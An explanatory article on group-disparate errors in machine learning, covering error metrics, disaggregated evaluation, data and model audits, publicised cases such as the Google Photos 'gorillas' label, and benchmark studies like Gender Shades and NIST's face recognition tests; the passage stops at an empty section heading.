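# Unanticipated group-disparate errors in machine learning and how training data is audited for them

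## What a group-disparate error is

A group-disparate error is a machine learning error whose rate or kind differs substantially between demographic groups, such as ethnic groups, speakers of different dialects, or women and men. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites several well-known cases. Commercial speech recognisers got far more words wrong for Black speakers than for white ones, and programs that name household objects did worse on photographs from poorer homes and countries. Such an error is unanticipated if the system's developers neither intended it nor tested for it before release.

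### How models learn and how people count their errors

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates the process with an imaginary loan-approval system. A team collects records of past borrowers. Each record holds features (income, occupation, debts) and a label, the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict, which here is whether the person repaid. Out of 1,000 records, the team might use 600 to train the model, 100 to choose between versions of it, and 300 for a final test. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to shrink the average gap between its predictions and the labels. Every record usually counts the same in that average, so a group with few records has little effect on the result.

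Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in much the same way, except that the text supplies its own labels. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and training corrects it towards the one that follows. Before this training, the builders usually choose which documents to keep in the corpus using data filters, which are word lists or classifiers. Afterwards, people write or rate sample answers, and the model learns from those too.

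A model that answers yes or no can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. Suresh and Guttag point out that different people care about different errors. A loan applicant worries about being wrongly refused (a false negative), while a lender worries about a borrower who defaults (a false positive). A model can therefore treat two groups unequally even if it is equally accurate for both. For example, suppose a model assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, half of each group would repay, and the model gets 100 applicants wrong in each. In the first group, all the mistakes are loans to people who will default. In the second, all are refusals of people who would have repaid. Accuracy is 90% in both groups, but the false negative rate is 0% in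 the first and 20% in the second.

Speech recognition has its own measure, the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "he been working all day" and the transcript reads "he bean working day", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion for five spoken words, a rate of 40%.

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 95% of a system's cases come from group A and 5% from group B. If the system errs on 1% of group A's cases and 15% of group B's, its overall error rate is only 1.7%.

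| | Cases | Error rate | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,500 | 1% | 95 | 56% |
| Group B | 500 | 15% | 75 | 44% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1.7% | 170 | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 98.3%, but B makes up 5% of the cases and has 44% of the errors. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which group an improvement helps. A new version of the system that removed all 75 of B's errors would score 99.05%, and so would one that removed 75 of A's errors instead. In the second version, the ratio of B's error rate to A's would rise from 15 to about 71.

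The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group. In an extreme example from Barocas and colleagues, a model is tested on 100 items and gets all 90 from one group right and all 10 from another wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90%. The groups may also be intersections, such as Black women, because a model's errors on Black women can be hidden in the figures for Black people and for women. Figures for small groups are less certain because they are based on fewer cases.

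### Unequal errors, unequal outcomes and offensive output

People often use the word "bias" for all of this and much else. The entry on algorithmic bias in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the term as shorthand for problems at many steps, from framing a task to using the finished system. The term covers at least three different complaints, and the internal rules that Microsoft (2022) published as its Responsible AI Standard set a goal for each. One goal is similar quality of service across groups. Another concerns the rates at which groups receive resources and opportunities such as credit or jobs. A third concerns output that stereotypes, demeans or erases a group.

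Group-disparate errors belong mainly with the first goal. To find one, a tester needs to know the right answer for each case, such as what the speaker said or whether the patient was ill, whereas unequal outcomes can be found by counting the decisions each group received. A loan model could predict repayment perfectly and still refuse one group more often because its members earn less. That may be unjust, but it isn't a prediction error. A model can also approve equal shares of two groups but pick the wrong people in one of them.

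The harm in offensive output lies in how a system portrays people. Researchers call this representational harm and distinguish it from allocational harm, the unfair withholding of opportunities or resources. As an example of representational harm, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites a finding that a search engine returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". For language models, *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds "capability fairness" to these two, meaning performance that is equal across groups or justifiably different. The categories overlap in practice. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review that sorted published measures by type of harm, counted 104 under representational harm and 198 under allocative harm. It classified each measure by how its source had framed it, and found similar measures of unequal error under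 several headings.

A single system can show both unequal error and stereotyping. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested language models adapted for making decisions about places. On one collection of photographs, the models were more accurate than older image classifiers, but their mistakes were three to five times more clustered on the map. This clustering is unequal error because each photograph has a correct label. The same models also gave regions with poorer living conditions lower ratings on subjective topics such as attractiveness and morality. Those ratings are stereotyping rather than error, because such topics have no correct answer.

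A gap in error rates between groups does not always mean that the model is badly built. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will not generally perform equally well on groups whose circumstances differ. If one group of patients contains more borderline cases, any doctor or program will misjudge more of them. They also warn that the recorded labels used to count errors may themselves be wrong more often for one group than another. If doctors miss an illness more often in women, a model that copies the doctors will score well on the women in its test set. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that no one can detect such a fault without outside knowledge of how the data came to be skewed.

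### Unanticipated, deliberate and tolerated

You cannot tell from a table of error rates by group whether the builders knew about the disparity. That requires their documents or their own word. In the blog post that introduced its standard, Microsoft (2022) cited a March 2020 academic study that found speech-to-text error rates across the industry were nearly twice as high for some Black speakers as for white speakers. The company reviewed its own work and concluded that its testing before release had not properly covered the diversity of people's speech. It then hired a sociolinguist and began collecting more data. This is a fairly clear case of an unanticipated error, because there is no sign of intent and nobody had designed the test to find it.

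Deliberate discrimination differs from an unanticipated group-disparate error in intent, though the resulting figures may look alike. In the workshop report *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996) observed that society's prejudices can enter a technology through conscious effort or unconsciously, "even in spite of the best of intentions".

Operators know about some disparities and accept them for the sake of something else. Tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory of a face-search tool for the police national database, run at a low threshold, found false positive rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, with 9.9% for Black women, as reported in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial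 recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council had earlier ordered a higher threshold, so that the software returned only closer matches. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the old threshold was restored the following month. Whether or not the designers had foreseen the disparity, the operators were from then on knowingly accepting it in exchange for more leads. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it describes as having no statistically significant bias, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

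### Bias that appears only in use

Some disparities arise only when somebody puts a system to a particular use. Friedman and colleagues called this emergent bias and distinguished it from preexisting bias, which comes from society and its institutions, and technical bias, which comes from design choices and the limits of the equipment. Their example was American educational software that rewarded competitive play, which put pupils from cultures that prize cooperation at a disadvantage. The problem would hardly have shown up among the pupils its designers had in mind. The three categories can be hard to tell apart. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical critique, gives the example of an app that works only on certain kinds of phone, whose bias could be technical or emergent because the designers also misjudged which phones their users had.

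*Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) tests how well classifiers read handwritten ZIP Codes, the five-digit US postal codes. Wagstaff assembled 10,000 valid codes, each in one person's handwriting, from a standard, decades-old benchmark of single digits, and ran ordinary digit classifiers on them. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, misread 7% of the codes. When Wagstaff grouped the codes by their first two digits, which correspond to regions, its error rate ranged from 1% in a part of Massachusetts to 13% in Puerto Rico. A neural network misread 3% overall, ranging from 0% in Vermont to 8% in Los Angeles. But in the sector covering Colorado and Wyoming, its error rate was five percentage points higher than the support vector machine's.

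Wagstaff drew the writers at random, so the disparity does not reflect how Puerto Ricans write. It arises because some digits are harder to read than others and the codes of a region share their leading digits. Each sector had only about a hundred codes on average, so the extremes are rough figures, and real envelopes would differ from strings of separate digits, but the reasoning still holds. In a talk the same year, *Unfit for intended use* (2025), Wagstaff stressed that geographical bias is not defined for a model that reads isolated digits, so the generic test set cannot reveal it. Around half of the wrong readings were also valid codes for other places, so a sorting machine would have no immediate basis for rejecting them.

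### Where a disparity can enter

Suresh and Guttag trace harm to seven sources along the life of a system, from the state of the world before anyone collects data to the use of the finished product. The table follows their framework with three changes. It lists labelling separately from measurement. It adds a row for filtering, which they do not list separately, because filtering matters for language models. It also combines aggregation bias (a single model for groups that differ) and learning bias (training choices that widen the gaps in performance) in the row on fitting.

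| Stage | How a disparity enters | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | Accurate data carry an existing inequality into the model | Models of word meaning tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
| Sampling | The data contain too little of a group | About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection, come from the United States, 1% from China |
| Measurement | A proxy label, a recorded quantity in place of the real target, fits one group worse | Arrests stand in for crime where police patrol minority areas more heavily |
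| Labelling | People's judgements go into the labels | Managers' ratings stand in for a job candidate's ability |
| Filtering | A word list or classifier throws out more of one group's text | A blocked word has a harmless use in one community |
| Fitting | One rule covers groups for whom the same input means different things, or training sacrifices rare cases | A general language tool takes a local rapper's lyrics for aggression |
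| Testing | The benchmark has too few members of a group to expose its errors | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks |
| Use | People apply the output to a task the builders did not design it for | Courts use scores for the risk of future crime to help set the length of a sentence |

The stage determines which repair will work. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her colleague has a model that scores applicants for laboratory jobs and rates few women as suitable. He also adds records of women and retrains, but nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings and the new records contain more of the same ratings.

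### What a data audit and a model audit examine

Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" for tests of a system's output, because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed roles that also covers procedures and documents. AI researchers use the word more loosely. In their usage, a training data audit is a systematic examination of the data a model learned from, including who is in it, how people labelled it and what the filters removed. A model audit is a systematic test of the model's outputs, with or without access to the data. Microsoft's standard makes the two kinds of check separate requirements. Product teams must check whether their data sets include the groups at risk, and later measure the system's results for those groups against limits set in advance.

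*REVISE* (2020), which presents a tool for examining image collections, gives an example of what the first kind can find. It examined the New York portion of a set of driving videos that drivers had uploaded themselves, and sorted the city's ZIP Codes into ten bands by income. The two richest bands had far more images per square mile than the rest, and a large difference remained when images were counted per resident. Images from richer areas were also more likely to contain bicycles and pedestrians. A pedestrian detector trained on these videos might therefore fail in poorer streets, but confirming this would require building the detector and testing it there.

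A model audit measures the failure directly, and outsiders can often do one because it requires only the system's inputs and outputs. They can't audit systems whose outputs never become public. They also have trouble finding out why a system fails, though a well-designed test can narrow down the cause. Barocas and colleagues describe a study that compared speech recognisers on the same words spoken by Black and white speakers. Because the vocabulary and grammar were identical, the extra errors for Black speakers very probably came from the part of the system that models sound.

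Either kind of audit can miss what the other finds. A data audit of Wagstaff's digits would have found no regions to compare. In the imagined hiring case, if the manager had counted the people in his data set after enlarging it, he would have found plenty of women. But to see what was wrong with their ratings, he would have needed a separate record of how well the people he rated could do the job.

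## Case reports: errors noticed by the people they affected

Users, rather than auditors, discovered the best-known group-disparate errors. They saw an ordinary product fail on their own faces, families or languages and posted the evidence online. Journalists then asked the companies what had happened.

### Two cameras in 2009

In December 2009, a YouTube video embarrassed the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP). A white employee at a Texas vehicle dealership had posted it, and it showed her Black colleague trying out the webcam of an HP laptop, whose software was supposed to find and follow the user's face. The camera panned to follow her but stopped whenever he came into the frame. Time's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* looked into the cause and reported that the video had drawn almost two million views.

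HP's social media strategist, Tony Welch, replied in a blog post quoted in The Register's *HP probes 'racist' webcams* (2009). He wrote that the software used "standard algorithms" that measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and that it might have difficulty detecting a face if too little light fell on the user from the front. Product testers at Consumer Reports tried the webcam and agreed that lighting mattered. But Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009) adds that people with darker skin seemed to have to sit closer, so lighting was only part of the explanation. A rival company, Sensible Vision, told Time that its software had no trouble detecting the man's face in the same video.

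HP gave customers instructions for adjusting the camera's settings. It would not discuss how it had tested the webcam, so outsiders never learned whether anyone with dark skin had tried it before release. The error may not have come from machine learning. As Time explains, programmers can also write the rules for detecting a face by hand, and "standard algorithms" could mean either approach.

The same article describes a Nikon camera that kept displaying the message "Did someone blink?" when members of a Taiwanese-American family took smiling portraits of each other. The warnings stopped when one of them opened his eyes very wide. Such cameras discard detail before they analyse a picture, so an eye may be only a few pixels across, and a narrow open eye then looks like a half-closed one. The designers had to choose between missing some half blinks and raising false alarms for people with narrow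 eyes. Nikon said it was working to improve the warning's accuracy.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, sorted users' pictures into folders by what they showed. The following month Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, found a folder called "gorillas". It contained more than 80 photographs of a Black friend at a concert, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?*. Other reports differ on details such as whether Alciné was also in the pictures.

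The label was worse than an ordinary mistake because racists have long likened Black people to apes. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) describes how this comparison was used to justify slavery, colonialism and the Nazi genocide. Google said it was "appalled". BBC News' *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) reported that Google executive Yonatan Zunger told Alciné this had been high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". If he meant that literally, someone at Google had imagined such an error before the release, but testing did not catch it.

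Two former employees later told The New York Times that the error arose because the training images included too few Black people and the company had asked too few employees to try the feature (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). This is unusually good testimony for a case report, though it came eight years later and outsiders could not check it against the data. Such an error could also arise from the captions in training data. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* found dehumanising depictions of Black people, including images with the label "gorilla", in LAION, a large public collection of captioned pictures from the web. A model that learns from captions like these would need different captions as well as more pictures of Black people.

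Google's immediate fix was to stop the app from labelling anything a gorilla. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app again on animal photographs and reported that it still did not find gorillas. The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos, but the only primates it found were lemurs, although the collection also contained gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys. Apple's app behaved similarly, except that a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of Gorilla Tape, because the word was printed on it. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

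No later test of the gorilla search seems to have been published, so it is unknown whether the block is still in place in late 2026. Google Photos still appears to block other words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, while "hemp" returned the expected pictures.

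A block of this kind ensures that the app never again calls a person a gorilla, but it also makes the app miss every actual gorilla and prevents outsiders from finding out whether the underlying classifier has improved. It may have improved, since Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, returned pictures of other gorillas when the Times gave it a photograph of one, though it would not name the animal. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared the consequences of another mistake.

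Google caught a similar error years after the Photos incident. A person who had worked at the company told the Times that internal tests showed its Nest security camera mistaking some Black people for animals, and that engineers fixed the fault before customers got the product. Users therefore had no chance to notice and report it.

### A mistranslated greeting, 2017

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. Israeli police, who knew of earlier attacks with bulldozers, arrested him on suspicion of incitement. A police spokeswoman confirmed this to Magid (2017) for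 *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The police realised their mistake only while questioning him, and released him after several hours.

Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager at Facebook, apologised to the man and his family. He said that the translations were improving but that such mistakes "might happen from time to time", and that the company had taken steps to address this one. Facebook did not say what had caused the error.

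Readers commenting on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested several explanations for the mistranslation. The man had used a colloquial greeting, roughly "may He give them a good morning". It is one letter away from a verb meaning "slaughter", and some readers thought the software had confused the two. Another found a rare dictionary sense of the greeting's verb, "to attack by morning". Another suspected that the greeting is more common in speech than in formal Arabic and so was missing from the software's training texts. Only this last explanation would imply more errors for people who write as they speak. The incident doesn't show which explanation is right, and one mistranslation can't show that Arabic speakers fared worse than others. Another reader complained that the same service had for months translated a Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas".

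The translation error led to an arrest because officers acted on it without asking anyone who knew the language. Either a better translator or a phone call to an Arabic-speaking colleague would have prevented the arrest.

### "Primates" in 2021 and "dog" in 2025

Facebook had a second case four years later. People who had watched a British newspaper's video featuring Black men saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". One of them sent a screenshot to Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, who tweeted it on a Thursday in September 2021. She also posted it in a forum for current and former staff, according to Mediaite's *Facebook Apologizes for AI Labeling Video of Black Men*. By Friday Facebook had apologised for an "unacceptable error" and switched off the whole topic recommendation feature. The video had been online for more than a year by then, according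 to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021), but nobody outside the company knows how long the prompt had been appearing.

Facebook said it was investigating the cause and that it knew its AI was "not perfect". This error is harder to accept as unforeseeable than Google's, because the gorilla incident had been notorious for six years and a test for this confusion would have been easy to think of. Facebook did not say in its statements whether it had run one.

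The most recent case is less well documented, because it rests on one customer's account and includes no reply from Apple. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching for "dog" on an iPhone and finding a portrait of his late grandmother, a Ghanaian woman who had lived past 100. The app offered no way to report the mistake, so Damien could only delete the picture or keep seeing it in searches for "dog". He asked Apple for a way to correct such results and submit them as training data.

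Blocking the word, as Google did with "gorilla", would hardly work here, because "dog" is a search that people actually use.

Damien blames the app's difficulty with dark skin, and he may be right. But he also reports that the error affected only one of several pictures of her. That picture was black and white, he had edited it to increase the contrast, and it showed a deeply wrinkled face resting on a pillow. Any of these could have contributed. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) gives an example in which rotating a picture was enough to cause such an error. Google's Gemma-3 model correctly described an upright portrait of an elderly man, but it described a proboscis monkey when the picture was turned on its side and a gorilla when it was upside down. This is also only one model and one portrait, but it shows why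 a single mislabelled photograph cannot establish that skin colour was the cause.

### Equal errors, unequal harm

In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to different mistakes in photo search, using gender rather than race. They first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with women or men. An object counted as a stereotype only if more than half of the people asked about it agreed. Thirteen objects met this threshold, including handbags for women and trucks for men. For 18 others, such as keyboards and carrots, nobody saw any association.

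The researchers could then compare errors that look identical in a table of error rates. A search for "oven" that wrongly returns pictures of women reinforces a stereotype, one that wrongly returns pictures of men violates a stereotype, and a search for "bowl" that wrongly returns pictures of women does neither. In one experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found such errors on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated the stereotype-reinforcing errors about 1.1 points worse than the neutral ones. Men's ratings differed by about 0.2 points, which could be chance. Another experiment, with 300 people and a wider range of objects, found gaps of 0.7 points for women and 0.3 for men.

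Men objected more to some errors that violated stereotypes, especially when the software wrongly associated a man with something wearable, such as lipstick. Wang and colleagues suspect that anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people may explain this. They conclude that developers should not simply fix whichever errors people report as most harmful.

The researchers also looked for effects beyond hurt feelings. Each of 600 people saw one of the three kinds of results page, then answered questions about women and men and labelled some pictures. The researchers found no significant change in beliefs, attitudes or labelling, but they think such effects may be too slow and diffuse to show up in a single session.

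The same number of errors can therefore harm two groups unequally. The differences in these ratings were modest, but the experiments provide little evidence of how much worse a label like "gorilla" is, because they did not test racial insults and about three quarters of the participants were white.

### The missing denominator

One verified failure is enough to refute the claim that a product works for everyone. People can find one without access to code or training data, and publicity can get a feature switched off within a day. But a case report doesn't show how often the error occurs, because it doesn't include the number of times the system handled similar cases without the error.

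Headlines about offensive errors cannot alone show whether a system errs more often on one group. Suppose a photo app mislabels one portrait in a million as an animal, whatever the person's skin colour. In a billion portraits it will make 1,000 such mistakes, and if a tenth of the portraits show Black people, about 100 of the mistakes will too. Those 100 are the ones likely to cause outrage, and the headlines could look the same if the app erred ten times as often on Black faces. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the gorilla incident, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface. In Google's case, the former employees' account makes a real disparity likely, but that evidence came from inside the company rather than from the photographs.

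Measuring how often these errors occur requires testing models on a known set of people. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested several models on two collections of videos of people whose age, gender and apparent skin tone were recorded, so it could compare how often harmful results occurred in different groups. It counted a result as harmful if most of a model's five best-matching labels were harmful. The most common harmful labels were primates, followed by "pig" and "cockroach".

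Collecting more reports doesn't supply the denominator needed to estimate how common these errors are. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, lists 24 press reports for the gorilla case (Incident 16), including MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018). It lists 26 for the mistaken arrest (Incident 72), including Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017). The counts are similar even though the first case involves a fault in a service with a vast number of users and the second involves a single caption. They measure how much journalists wrote about each case, so the archive is useful mainly for finding cases.

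News coverage also mixes unequal error with other problems, such as stereotyping. For example, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reports overtly racist answers from AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for searches.

The people who reported these errors were atypical users who could recognise a software fault and knew where to complain. Alciné was a software engineer, Groves had worked at Facebook, and Damien wrote for a photography site. The Palestinian worker deleted his post and declined to speak to Magid, but his case became public because the police had arrested him.

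The people in these cases could all show the error to others. A wrong label on a photograph is obvious to anyone who knows the person in it, and a screenshot proves it. Suppose instead that a hospital doesn't offer a patient extra care because its software gave her a risk score of 0.2 when it should have been 0.6. She may not know that the score exists, and if she saw it, 0.2 would not look wrong or insulting. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, observes that people often cannot tell why a system reached a decision about them, and so cannot judge whether it discriminated. His examples include a British medical school that in the 1980s sorted applications with a program modelled on its staff's earlier choices. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background. But the school had far more applicants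 than places, so a rejection letter gave no reason for suspicion. Only someone who could compare the decisions on many applicants could see the pattern.

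## Benchmark tests of face and speech recognition

A benchmark test measures how often a system makes errors, which case reports cannot do because they lack the total number of attempts. Testers assemble samples for which they know both the right answer and each person's group, run the system on all of them, and compare the groups' error rates. Others can repeat the test on the same samples when a new version of the system comes out.

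A benchmark test's result depends on how the testers choose and label the samples. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has run the largest tests of face recognition. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the laboratory lacks detailed ethnicity records for its photographs and uses country of birth instead. It therefore includes only countries with little recent migration from other continents, such as Poland and Nigeria, and leaves out France, Britain and the United States.

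The samples should also be alike in other respects. If one group's photographs are darker or its recordings noisier, the test partly measures differences in the camera or microphone. Each group must be large enough, because a system that makes no mistakes on 100 people could still have a true error rate of almost 3%.

### Gender Shades

As a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joy Buolamwini worked with face-tracking software that did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. As an undergraduate, she had used her roommate's face to get a robot to play peekaboo. She later built a benchmark with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which they published in *Gender Shades* (2018).

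Buolamwini and Gebru tested how accurately commercial programs classified faces as women's or men's, a narrower task than recognising people. Existing benchmarks contained few dark-skinned women, so they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight, and counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. The table gives the share of faces that each company's program misclassified. The last column comes from a retest that Raji and Buolamwini published the following year in *Actionable Auditing*.

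| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Considering skin type and gender together matters most for Face++, a Chinese product. It did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so a test using only men would have shown no disparity by skin type.

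Most of the darker-skinned politicians came from Africa and most of the lighter-skinned ones from the Nordic countries, so the two groups' photographs could also have differed. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament has members of many skin types, and found a similar pattern. This makes differences in how countries photograph their politicians an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't show whether the errors were caused by skin colour itself or by something associated with it, such as hairstyle or make-up.

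All three companies had released new, more accurate versions by the time of the retest. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. The contrast suggests that publicity had moved the other three companies to act. But the retest used the same photographs as the first study, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other faces.

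Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software. It also objected that they had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, and that the results didn't apply to facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. The second objection is correct. NIST also lists the confusion of analysis with recognition among the faults of public reporting on the subject, and its 2019 study advised caution in drawing conclusions from work such as Buolamwini's, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. But the objection doesn't excuse the errors of a product that companies were selling for facial analysis. When NIST tested recognition, it also found large disparities. *Gender Shades* had prompted those tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated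 Cognitec software*.

### Matching faces: NIST's tests

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program counts the pair as a match. In one-to-one matching, the program checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. In one-to-many searching, it compares one photograph with all those in a database, which NIST calls the gallery. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

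False negatives and false positives have different consequences. In NIST's announcement of its 2019 study, Patrick Grother, who leads the tests, said that a false negative on a phone "might be merely an inconvenience", because the owner can try again. A false positive in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

The 2019 study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people to test algorithms submitted by companies and laboratories around the world. According to NIST's summary, the main result was that false positive rates differed far more between groups than false negative rates did, for many of the algorithms but not all. In searches of 1.6 million American police photographs, the team found higher false positive rates for Black women, though not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

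The Security Industry Association, a trade group, argued that such ratios sound worse than they are. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* takes an example from the study in which the false positive rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but it was still only one comparison in a thousand.

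That may be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but a search can involve millions of comparisons. NIST answers the same "so what?" with an invented example. A gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The program wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. The chance that a search wrongly returns somebody is roughly the number of people in the gallery who could be confused with the person, multiplied by the false positive rate per comparison:

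- for a woman, 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2
- for a man, 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

If 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery walk past the camera, the system will raise about 200 false alarms for the women and 8 for the men, although women are the minority in the gallery. The formula doesn't fit every product, because some search algorithms keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows.

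### Why false positives and false negatives differ by different amounts

False negatives and false positives have different causes. False negatives depend strongly on picture quality, according to *FRTE Demographics*, the page that collects NIST's results on the subject. Poor lighting can leave a dark-skinned face underexposed, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person photographs the face at an angle. The program then gives two pictures of the same person a low similarity score. Better photography can prevent many of these errors.

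False positives happen even with excellent portraits. They are more common in one group than another when a program gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from that group, which can happen if the training images contained few people from it. Critics say that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that its collection doesn't cover every kind of poor photograph, but replies that disparities in false positives can appear even with good ones.

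Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A system usually applies a single threshold to everyone, because it has no way to adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. Suppose the threshold is 60 and a program scores every comparison within group B five points higher than the equivalent comparison within group A. Comparisons within group B will then reach 60 more often, whether the photographs show the same person or two different people, so group B gets more false positives and fewer false negatives. Which group is worse off depends on the use. At a stadium that screens for banned visitors, members of B are more likely to be stopped by mistake, whereas members of A are more likely to be refused at a door that opens by face recognition.

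### Where the disparities stand in 2026

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, and some developers have reduced the disparities. But Grother (2026) reported in a June talk, *Face Recognition*, that false positive rates still varied by group for most of the algorithms submitted to NIST's one-to-one test. Singal (2026) described the same situation in September in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. These false positive rates tend to be higher for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young.

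The averages hide large differences between algorithms. Grother gave the example of a 2023 algorithm with a threshold meant to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The algorithm wrongly matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. He also showed that some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates on Chinese faces, so high rates for East Asians are not inevitable.

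In NIST's current one-to-many test, one algorithm's false positive rate per search was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. The 200-fold figure partly reflects the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, and so gave more chances for a false match among East Asian women. Dividing each rate by the number of people in that group, as NIST does to estimate the rate per comparison, lowers the ratio to about 60. Because the ratio depends on the gallery's makeup, it can't be carried over to another gallery.

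NIST advises buyers to "know your algorithm" and to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, which increases false negatives for everyone. Buyers also need to check which version they have. Biometric Update reported that when Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the police face-search tool, the Home Office was still using a 2020 release that the supplier had since upgraded several times.

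### When fairness metrics disagree

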